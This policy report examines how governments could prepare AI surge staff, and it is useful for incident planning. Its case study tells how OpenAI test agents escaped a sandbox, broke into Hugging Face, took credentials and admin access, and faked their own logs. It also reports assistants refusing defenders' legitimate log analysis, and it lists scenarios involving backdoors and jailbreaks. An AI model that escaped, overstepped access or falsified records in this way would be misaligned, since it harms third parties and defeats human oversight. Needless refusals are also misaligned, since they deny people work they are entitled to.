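# Preparing government surge staff for AI-related incidents through exercises and training

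## What is a surge workforce, and why might AI incidents need one?

A surge workforce is a pool of people a government can call on for days or weeks when an emergency is more than its permanent staff can handle. Disaster agencies have run such pools for years. In June 2026, the US president ordered work to begin on one for artificial intelligence (AI), where most leading specialists work outside government.

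Suppose the operators of a power grid suspect that the AI system guarding their network contains a hidden backdoor, and that a hostile state has just used it. Switching the system off would leave the grid exposed. The federal agency that steps in wants twenty specialists by the next day to read the system's logs, find the backdoor's trigger and judge whether other systems share the flaw. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, found that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Getting new hires a badge, a laptop and access to the right files then normally takes a few more weeks. Twenty specialists is also a large number for this field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which one of the report's interviewees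 called the government's leading group on AI assessment, had slightly over twenty staff at the time.

### The terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse, theft or failure causes or nearly causes serious harm. Official definitions differ. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* classes an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm, and as an "AI hazard" if it could plausibly do so. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). A definition used for staff planning should include near misses. For example, extra specialists could do most good when a model has been stolen but nobody has yet misused it, which is only a hazard under the OECD's definition.

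The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI incident response" differently, in terms of degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether from malfunction or attack. This definition fits a broken system better than a working one that someone uses to commit a crime.

The word "surge" has a longer history in health care. *Surge capacity*, a paper on hospital planning, describes a facility's ability to expand beyond its regular operations and take in more patients after a disaster. The comparison is only partly useful for AI incidents, because a hospital in that position mostly needs more of what it already has, while an agency facing an AI incident may need a kind of specialist it has never employed.

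A reserve is a surge workforce that the government recruits and vets in advance. Its members keep their ordinary jobs until the government calls them up. Activation is the formal decision to call them up and the steps that bring them to work. Onboarding is the paperwork, access, equipment and instruction that each person needs before starting.

Surge staff have to fit into somebody else's chain of command. Many US responders use an incident command system, a standard way to divide roles and authority in an emergency. *The Incident Command System*, a short guide from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes an incident commander who oversees four sections: operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. Because every agency uses the same layout, people who have learned it beforehand can find their place in it even if they have never met, but a researcher from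 an AI company probably hasn't learned it.

Governments rehearse all this in exercises, which differ in how much of the response staff actually carry out. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* sets out the usual scale. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented emergency, often while a facilitator gives them injects, which are pieces of news that force a decision. In a functional exercise, staff perform their real coordination tasks in real time, but nobody deploys, and the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. A full-scale exercise moves people and equipment as though the emergency were real. In the grid case, officials in a tabletop exercise would discuss whom to call, while duty staff in a functional exercise would issue the request and assign the work. A full-scale exercise would test whether twenty people could enter the building and log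 in.

### Permanent staff, a reserve or improvised help

A government can employ specialists itself, keep a reserve of them, or look for them once an incident begins. The last option requires no advance decision or budget, so it is the default when nobody has prepared. It can work to a degree. US contracting experts told O'Brien and colleagues that agencies can redirect existing contractors more easily than they can sign new ones, if the contract allows it. Those contractors already have clearances and know the systems. But new contracts often take several months or more, and agencies that do not share information could bid against each other for the same few experts.

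Some programmes fall between these categories, such as the US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office launched in December 2025. It aims to place 1,000 early-career technologists across agencies for two-year stints, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. Its members work for the government full time, so they would already be in place when an incident began. But they must first go through the normal security clearance process, which typically takes months or more, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Early-career generalists also may not include anyone who knows how to search a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) for a backdoor.

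### The case for surge staff

*Building AI Surge Capacity* bases its argument for a surge workforce on where AI experts work. Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, and universities, non-profit groups and federally funded research centres employ more. Government teams are small and already busy. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired roughly fifty people for an AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them have since left. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also concludes that advanced technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies. *Building AI Surge Capacity* relies on interviews and public information, and describes its map of outside talent as a best guess. Still, the gap between outside and government staffing is large enough that the argument would hold even if the estimates were well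 off.

Top researchers at frontier AI companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal pay stops at six. Keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would cost more than agencies could afford, and existing pay ceilings would probably forbid it. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, adds that government also cannot compete because hiring is slow and rules make recruits sell their shares. A reserve shortens the time for which anyone has to accept lower pay, though the pay gap remains. O’Brien and colleagues suggest that employers make up the difference as far as the law allows.

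AI skills also go out of date quickly. Reservists keep theirs current by working on the latest systems in their ordinary jobs for most of the year, and their employers pay for the learning. This is a good argument for using reservists at an agency whose experts would otherwise drift into administration, but a weaker one for a team like CAISI, whose daily work includes evaluating AI models.

Finally, AI incidents vary in the skills they require. O'Brien and colleagues sort the relevant skills into eight categories and match them to seven hypothetical crises. The theft of a model with strong biological design abilities calls for two of the categories, while a backdoor in critical infrastructure calls for six. A permanent team large enough to handle the backdoor would leave many people idle during the theft, whereas a reserve lets the agency call only the people it needs. A reserve also lets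 the agency change the mix of skills as the technology changes, without dismissing anyone.

Another advantage often given for a reserve is speed. A reserve is fast only because its organisers have done the slow work of selection, clearance and ethics checks before the incident. Speed is therefore a strong reason to prefer a reserve to improvisation, but not to permanent staff, who respond fastest because they are already at their desks.

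### The case for permanent staff

Surge staff cannot direct themselves. They need someone who knows which office can order what, who must sign, which earlier decisions limit the next one, and whether a specialist's advice answers the agency's actual question. O'Brien and colleagues accept this. Their interviews suggested that project management and leadership may have to come from established staff with extra training, because those jobs are hard to do on a short assignment. One interviewee said the cyber agencies have an acute shortage of people who can manage projects that combine AI and cybersecurity. If that is right, an influx of excellent specialists could overwhelm an agency that has nobody to assign them work.

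For disaster response, US law already requires enough full-time, highly trained people "to lead and manage" the federal Surge Capacity Force, according to the statute quoted in DHS's *Surge Capacity Force Concept of Operations* (2010). Contracting rules similarly require an agency to keep enough expertise of its own to oversee contractors whose work comes close to core government functions, and they bar contractors from directing federal employees.

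Permanent staff also have no other employer, whereas a reservist from an AI company returns to it afterwards and often owns shares in it. This conflict of interest matters most when the company's own product has caused the incident, which is also when its employees know most. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and gained unauthorised internet access, the first publicly known incident of its kind according to CNAS. OpenAI's own employees would presumably be best placed to explain such an event, and a government without its own experts would have to trust their account or ask a competitor.

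Employers may also refuse to lend their specialists during a crisis because they need them too. Conflict-of-interest rules can limit what reservists do for the government, but they cannot require employers to release them.

Much of the work comes before a reserve is activated. Somebody has to recognise that a system's strange behaviour is an incident, decide that it exceeds what the agency can handle, identify which skills are missing and know how to call up the reserve. This is partly why CNAS wants Congress to fund CAISI properly as the federal centre of technical AI expertise.

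### Where the two compete

There is still a case for a reserve, but for a limited role. Permanent staff can watch for incidents, assess them and direct the response, while a reserve can supply extra people and rare skills for a few weeks. Neither group does the other's job well. A government therefore needs to know how many permanent staff it must have before extra people become useful, but nobody has tested this for AI incidents.

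The White House memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring in technical AI talent faster. It also orders work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts who would help "as needed". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* interprets the reserve as an implicit recognition that government cannot permanently hire the people a crisis requires. That interpretation is fair but incomplete, since the hiring order shows that the government is still trying. Mahmood would likewise fund both the Tech Force and a part-time reserve attached to it.

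A reserve and an agency's own team compete for the same budgets and some of the same people. Clearing reservists is fairly cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so a hundred would cost at least about $500,000, less than one top frontier researcher can earn in a year. But a reserve also needs a permanent office to recruit members, check their conflicts of interest, train them and handle requests from other agencies. The hiring managers and technical staff who could run that office are the same people an agency would want to build its own team. O'Brien and colleagues consider housing a reserve in the standards institute that contains CAISI, but worry that CAISI's limited resources and heavy workload leave little room for it.

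A reserve can also become an excuse for neglecting regular staff. FEMA's recent experience is a warning, although it comes from hurricanes and fires. In February 2025, after more than a decade of staffing difficulties, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) put FEMA's disaster workforce on its list of high-risk problems. That September, FEMA told GAO that it planned to fill gaps during emergencies with help such as the Surge Capacity Force, which consists largely of federal employees from outside the agency. That force was also shrinking, from 600 members available for the 2025 hurricane season to 240 for 2026, according to ASIS International, the security professionals' association. An AI reserve drawn from outside government would not shrink just because the government cut its own payroll, but it would depend on employers' willingness to release staff and would still need managers inside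 government.

### Why a list of names is not enough

The cheapest reserve is a spreadsheet of experts who have said they would help. It would save the government from spending the first hours of an incident asking around for contacts, but nearly all the other preparation would still need to be done.

The 2010 plan for the Surge Capacity Force shows the difference clearly because it counted untrained people separately. Every DHS employee below the most senior ranks belonged automatically to the bottom tier, along with their counterparts across the federal executive branch. Anyone deployed from that tier first had to go to a processing centre for basic training and a skills check. The department planned to train only 7 per cent of its employees outside FEMA for the tier above. The plan also required designated members to have a valid badge, a current security investigation and a government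 travel card, and to be ready to leave within 48 hours. Nobody could deploy without an active entry in the database and a current telephone number, and each person had to accept the assignment personally when called.

Training also matters once surge staff arrive. GAO found that undertrained surge responders were among the problems federal agencies faced when several disasters overlapped in late 2024 and early 2025. Those responders were federal employees, already used to government forms and hierarchy, so AI specialists from companies and universities would have more to learn.

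Individual training does not solve the problem of coordination. Former US officials told O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failure, because their members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together or in a federal response. They can be unsure who is in charge, expect different things of their roles and take too long to fit in. Even an excellent chemist and an excellent machine-learning researcher may not learn to understand each other's vocabulary before a crisis ends. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and the agencies they would serve work through a simulated crisis and then discuss what went wrong. They suggest holding the exercises alongside major AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway.

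## Which AI incidents should governments prepare for, and what would surge staff do?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little human direction.) Both companies have published detailed accounts, so the incident is a good case for working out what surge staff would do.

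### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software by running agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had also turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, but they found a way out through a supporting service and went looking for the test answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

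The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several of the company's computer clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They took private data and credentials along the way. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, through a group of related security alerts, which it uses language models to sort. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The disclosure, dated 16 July, correctly attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent, but Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was.

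OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but its staff did not at first connect this with the incident at Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

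OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. On 5 July, after the supporting service went down, OpenAI staff noticed odd activity on it, opened a security incident and rebuilt the service. Agents reached the internet again within two days of the rebuild.

Whether this counts as a loss-of-control incident depends on the definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. OpenAI's agents plainly escaped their constraints. The case was mild because OpenAI could stop them once it knew about them. But for about ten days nobody knew they needed to be stopped, and planners should count that as a loss of control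 too.

### What governments did

Federal agencies played little visible part. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, was briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Hugging Face had called the FBI before it learned from OpenAI of the agents' role, but Reuters could not establish whether the bureau opened an investigation (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). In late August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added two software flaws to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI lists both among the flaws its agents used. OpenAI's account of the initial response names the security firm CrowdStrike, outside lawyers, two research groups and the affected companies, but no government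 team.

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena argued in July that the law might not cover this incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke deception. On 10 August an official from the governor's emergency office told a state hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is relevant to whether they deceived OpenAI.

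Most other government efforts were to investigate afterwards. The attorneys general of California and Alabama opened investigations, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. The subcommittee's chairman said that OpenAI's chief executive had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The White House prefers cooperation with industry to new rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a network linking government and companies should adapt to a breach and fix it quickly, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the White House's framework for frontier models included no process for public incident reporting. Hugging Face had told the public and law enforcement by July 16, but OpenAI still needed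 its own alert and another four days to make the connection. Such a network needs someone whose job is to take a victim's findings to the developers.

### What surge staff could have done

Surge staff would not have stopped the break-in. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face's own staff dealt with it. Even a reserve whose members could leave within 48 hours, as the 2010 disaster plan required, would probably have arrived after the agents had gone. But agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July some of them gained administrator control of part of its cloud systems. Tracing the break-in to OpenAI a few days sooner might have prevented that.

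The incident and the RAND report suggest six tasks for surge staff: confirming that AI is involved, analysing the system, advising on containment, preserving evidence, briefing leaders and helping affected organisations. These are inferences from one real event and one set of proposals.

Responders who confirm that AI is involved also need to find out whose it is. Hugging Face could tell it was dealing with an agent from the thousands of actions coming from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but it could not tell which model was behind them. Cyber investigators always want to know who the attacker is, but in this case the answer would also have told them who could switch the attacker off. A simple comparison settled the question, because the same credentials, server name and storage account turned up in both investigations. An official could have asked every large developer to search its logs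 for those details as soon as Hugging Face had them. This would have required trusted contacts and some authority more than rare technical skill.

AI specialists matter most in analysing the system. Malware analysts can take a malicious program apart to see what it does, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, and the developer holds the training records. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for getting round missing or broken tools, which may have encouraged the behaviour. Running the model again may not explain the behaviour, since models can behave differently under test, as Somani and colleagues warn. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, carried out an outside review, but OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how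 well its safeguards had worked. Government analysts might get fuller access, but only if the agency that called them up had the legal power to demand it.

Analysts' AI tools can also refuse to help during an incident. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, but Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work because of their safety rules, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. A reserve should do the same, and a US reserve would have to decide in advance whether a Chinese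 model is acceptable.

Advice on containment starts with ordinary cyber measures. Both companies rebuilt machines, and Hugging Face replaced credentials. Somani and colleagues call firewalls and malware detection essential but say they may not be enough, especially if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. OpenAI's experience supports this view. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI eventually shut down every workload that used the family of research models, locked away the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and stopped training the model chiefly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Surge staff could advise on how much to shut down and whether a shutdown would do more harm than good,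 as it might in a power grid.

Rebuilding a machine can destroy the evidence on it, so somebody has to decide what to copy first. In an AI incident, the evidence includes the exact version of the model, its instructions, the safeguards in force and any messages between agents. If agents have altered their own logs, investigators also need records that the agents could not reach. Unlike human intruders, AI models can leave a written record of their reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The evidence may also be used in court. In September, a legal group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for an order to keep its agents out of other people's systems.

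Leaders would want to know whether the harm was continuing, how hard the sandbox had been to escape, how the models differed from public ones and how difficult they were to stop, all of which Arnold and Llerena list as open questions. Whoever briefs them must also keep correcting the account. For example, Hugging Face had to clarify that the agents had used an unsecured application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and had not hacked Modal itself. Leaders also have to decide whether to declare an emergency, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for doing so in a loss-of-control incident. OpenAI had a similar problem internally. It concluded that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual safety or security categories, and it is now writing down who may pause a system, isolate it or approve its return.

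Affected organisations may need help they cannot buy quickly. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own engineers, but a hospital or a small agency would have far less in-house technical expertise. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports that former officials and security experts think federal systems could suffer similar accidental breaches because of ageing technology, contractors and agencies' own use of AI.

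Much of the July response was ordinary cyber work that required no AI specialists. Surge staff with AI skills would therefore be most useful when added to a cyber team that already knows how to remove an intruder.

### Matching people to the tasks

O'Brien and colleagues describe eight categories of talent, which governments can use as a starting point for deciding whom to recruit. We inferred the tasks matched to each category below from their descriptions.

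| Category | What these specialists do | Tasks they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop ways to understand, control and secure AI systems | Analysing the system |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Stress-test models, find weaknesses, do immediate forensic analysis | Confirming AI involvement; analysing the system; preserving evidence |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study how models behave together and prevent collusion | Analysing the system; advising on containment |
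| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Watch computing use in real time; roll back or shut down systems | Confirming AI involvement; advising on containment |
| Adversarial defence | Protect systems under attack, secure weights, remove backdoors | Advising on containment; helping affected organisations |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Block jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and secure the interfaces to a model | Advising on containment; helping affected organisations |
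| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated data and verify where data came from | Analysing the system; preserving evidence |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's security controls against official standards | Briefing leaders; helping affected organisations |

Briefing leaders fits the typology's eight categories least well. Knowing the standards helps, but the job is mostly explaining uncertain findings to decision-makers. The categories cover only technical specialists, so an agency that recruited only from them could have nobody to write the briefing.

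### Seven scenarios from 2025

Planners were working on these questions before July 2026. In 2024 Wasil, Smith, Katzke and Bullock, in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats to national security. O'Brien and colleagues built on that work the following year with seven invented crises:

- A company releases a model that can work out classified facts about US spy satellites from public information.
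- A military warning system starts issuing alerts without the human checks it is supposed to wait for.
- A hostile state activates a backdoor in critical infrastructure, as in the power-grid example.
- A US intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes during a test and copies itself across networks.
- Hackers steal a model with strong biological design abilities and publish its weights.
- An attacker jailbreaks a frontier model and uses it to create a new pathogen.
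- A drug company's agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

Model evaluation is listed as required talent for all seven scenarios, and foundational research for six. Application-layer security specialists are listed for none, even though the pathogen scenario begins with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks are what these specialists work on. A recruiter who only counted how often each category appears would leave them out, which would probably be a mistake.

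The researchers asked AI security practitioners for ideas, then kept seven scenarios that were plausible within two to five years, were the federal government's responsibility, and allowed AI specialists to add substantial value. The scenarios can help identify which specialists a crisis might need, but they cannot show how often a crisis would need them, because the researchers excluded scenarios in which specialists would add little.

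### A more systematic way to choose scenarios

Any hand-picked list reflects the worries of the people who made it. The US government once built a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, of which 12 concerned terrorism, and the list leaned heavily towards terrorism as a result. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give this example and propose a method that makes such choices visible:

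1. Choose the classes of threat. They use four: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats.
2. Choose three either-or questions, or axes, for each class. For cyber threats, the axes are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts alone or waits for human approval.
3. Write a scenario for every combination of answers. Three axes with two answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios per class. Where several scenarios fit one combination, take the most severe.
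4. List what a government might need to do, with each capability as an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment". The team listed 65.
5. Rate each capability against each scenario. Three yes-or-no gates come first: whether the capability is applicable, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. Two three-point scales follow, one for effectiveness and one for harmful side effects. Raters give their reasons before their scores.
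6. Choose a decision rule and see which capabilities satisfy it most often.

In one hypothetical scenario, an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers, and the capability being rated is ordering a cloud company to shut it down. A rater might judge this capability applicable and necessary, but not deployable without preparation because no official has clear authority to give the order. The rater might also give it 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects, since the shutdown would disrupt some other customers. With these ratings, the scenario would count under the "no-regret" rule, which includes scenarios where a capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. The rule ignores the deployability gate, which is used to determine whether the government has to prepare the capability in advance.

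Four classes of eight scenarios should make 32, but the paper gives the full matrix as 65 capabilities by 28 scenarios. Only 13 of the 65 capabilities have been rated so far, each at most twice and only by the paper's own authors.

In this pilot, the coordination capabilities (mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries) ranked at or near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32 per cent. If the pattern is real, it suits having permanent staff coordinate and surge specialists help with containment, but the pilot did not examine surge staff.

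Loss of control looked hardest to handle. In some of those scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, meaning that a gap in any one would make the response fail. They thought existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber threats than to loss of control or concentration of power. Overall, they judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation.

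The pilot is too small to show much about what governments need. The same team wrote the scenarios, chose the capabilities and scored them, and with at most two ratings, it is hard to tell a finding from one person's opinion. With 28 scenarios, 4 per cent is about one scenario and 32 per cent is about nine, so a few changed scores could reorder the list. The pilot also favoured severe scenarios, which makes preparation look more necessary. Mengesha and colleagues say that they treat the rankings as tentative and present the pilot as a demonstration of the method. The July incident is slight evidence against the need for government preparation, because the two companies stopped the agents with little visible help from government, but it was much milder than the crises in the pilot.

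### If nobody can predict the next incident

One objection to this planning is that nobody will have imagined the next incident. Britain's pandemic planning supports this objection. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19, and AI changes faster than influenza does. O'Brien and colleagues accept that future crises may fall outside their categories, and argue that this is a reason to build flexible capacity. On this view, a government should prepare for tasks that recur in many different crises.

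The six tasks recur across scenarios, but they change a good deal from one to another. Confirming that AI is involved could take weeks after a pathogen attack but no time after the theft of a model. Containment in July meant shutting down OpenAI's evaluations, whereas responders in the power-grid example might have to keep the system running. Once thieves have published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and specialists can only judge how dangerous the model is and help limit its misuse. Clearances, equipment, contacts and reporting lines therefore carry over between scenarios better than technical knowledge does.

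The July incident is a rough test of the scenarios O'Brien and colleagues had published eight months earlier. One of them involved an agent escaping from a sandbox during a test, as happened in July. Its list of talent also fits the incident well, because it includes specialists in how agents interact, and the OpenAI agents had been leaving each other messages on an improvised bulletin board. But in the scenario the agent belonged to the US government, which would have known whose it was and spent its time searching for copies. In July the agents belonged to a company that did not know they had escaped. Officials who had practised only the scenario would have been ready to search for copies, but less ready to ask developers to check their logs.

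A government reserve may also be useless in some crises. Mengesha and colleagues' concentration-of-power class includes officials using an AI system to seize power, and those officials may control the decision to call up the reserve. None of the seven scenarios from 2025 covers this possibility.

A planner can still choose scenarios that force people to do the tasks differently. One might involve a developer that denies responsibility, and another a system that nobody can safely switch off. In a third, criminals could be running a freely available model, with no developer to call. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), experts expected that within months such models would match what OpenAI's agents had done. An accidental break-in at a federal agency belongs on the list too, because similar incidents have already happened. Mission Local reported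 that, after the July disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Planners would then have to turn each scenario into an exercise and replace it when the technology changes. The US planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

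## What have governments set up so far?

The US government has ordered work on a reserve of outside AI experts, but by early December 2026 it had not announced any members. China has added AI to its national emergency plan and issued guidance to companies on handling incidents. Rules in the European Union and some US states mostly concern how quickly developers must report incidents. A government can issue an order without funding it, or hire people and never rehearse with them, so it helps to check orders, funding, hiring and exercises separately.

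### The US order

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, includes one paragraph on the AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The reserve is meant to have "non-governmental AI talent" support federal work on "AI national security issues, as needed". The director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, leads work on the reserve in coordination with the secretary of homeland security. OPM must also consult defence, energy, intelligence and budget officials and several White House advisers.

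OPM had 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, and a few planning meetings would satisfy that wording. The memorandum sets no date by which the reserve must have members. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes the memorandum as "establishing" the reserve, which overstates what the memorandum requires.

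The memorandum does not require reservists to train or take part in exercises. It orders an AI curriculum, also within 120 days, but only for staff of the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The curriculum is meant to teach them to use AI systems properly and keep up with what the systems can do. OPM could open it to reservists, but they would still need to learn how a federal emergency response works. The memorandum also suggests "joint AI red-team exercises" with companies, but those would test a system's defences, not the government's ability to call people up.

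The reserve has no dedicated money either. The memorandum is subject to available appropriations, so OPM must fund the reserve from existing budgets or ask Congress for more money.

It is also unclear how far the reserve is meant for emergencies. The order appears in a section called "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", and most of the memorandum is about speeding up military and intelligence use of AI. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in an order, and it doesn't define "AI national security issues". A hostile state's backdoor in the power grid would surely qualify as such an issue, but an accident between two private companies, like the one in July, might not.

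The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It also doesn't address whether those companies' employees could still join the reserve, even though they might be the people an incident requires.

A later president could also cancel the reserve. This memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* recommends that Congress write the memorandum's major elements into law. If those included the reserve, it would be harder to abolish, and Congress could give it its own budget.

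### The withdrawn recruitment page

On 1 December, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment page for an on-call AI reserve at scout.gov, then took it down. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), published on the news site Dagens, retells the newspaper's story and does not independently confirm it. However, an OPM spokesperson told the Washington Sun that staff had published the draft by mistake and that it reflected the president's order, so the page was real. Its details still come from a single newspaper and could change before OPM publishes a final version.

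According to the draft, volunteers from private technology companies would keep their ordinary jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies. They would tell officials when advanced AI can and cannot be trusted, and what its weaknesses mean for critical systems. That fits two of the tasks the July incident suggested for surge staff: analysing the system and briefing leaders. It is less clear whether the volunteers would do hands-on work such as containing an agent or preserving evidence.

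The focus on the Defense Department is surprising, because the memorandum gives the coordinating role to the secretary of homeland security. An attack on a power grid or a hospital would normally involve civilian agencies first. If only the Pentagon could call on the reserve, those agencies would still have to improvise.

Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If OPM recruits only people who already hold clearances, it can avoid months of waiting but will miss researchers who have never needed one. If it sponsors new clearances, it has to recruit well before an emergency.

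Reservists would probably become special government employees, federal appointees expected to serve at most 130 days a year under somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules. Members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, had the same status and faced heavy ethical scrutiny. Officials said reservists would never advise on matters tied to their own employers, and according to the draft, OPM was still working out the conflict rules with federal ethics officials. In July, such a rule would have kept OpenAI's employees from advising the government on OpenAI's agents, although investigators could still have questioned them as company staff. "It has been tried, and it has been difficult," Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told the Washington Sun of such arrangements.

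OPM has not announced how many people it wants, when recruitment will open, who may activate the reserve or how quickly members must arrive. It has also not published a budget or any plan for training and exercises. As of early December, the president has ordered the reserve and OPM has drafted an advertisement for it, but there is no public sign that the reserve has received funding, recruited members or held an exercise.

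### Other US bodies with similar names

Several other US initiatives have names that are easy to confuse with the reserve.

| Name | What it is | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Outside experts who keep their ordinary jobs until called | Ordered in June; no members announced |
| US Tech Force | Engineers in two-year government posts | About 500 in place |
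| War Force | A Pentagon recruitment effort within the Tech Force | Launched in June |
| AI Force | An idea that Trump compared to the Space Force | No detailed plan |
| Super Intelligence Force | An AI task force led by the director of national intelligence | Announced in October |

The Tech Force is the only one of the five with a published headcount. It had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). That is half its original target of 1,000, eleven months after launch. The War Force is part of the same programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*), so it is not a second pool of people to call on in an emergency.

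The AI Force is much vaguer. Trump gave few details of its mission, authority or place in government when he raised it in September, according to *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* (Graham, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force has a leader, Jay Clayton, but the Washington Examiner described it in October as a task force, not a reserve.

Tech Force members could still help in an emergency, since they already work in agencies and some will know the affected systems. But moving them would leave their usual jobs undone. Mahmood's proposal for a part-time reserve attached to the Tech Force could keep some of them available after their two-year terms, none of which end before December 2027. Unlike new recruits from AI companies, they would already know how an agency works.

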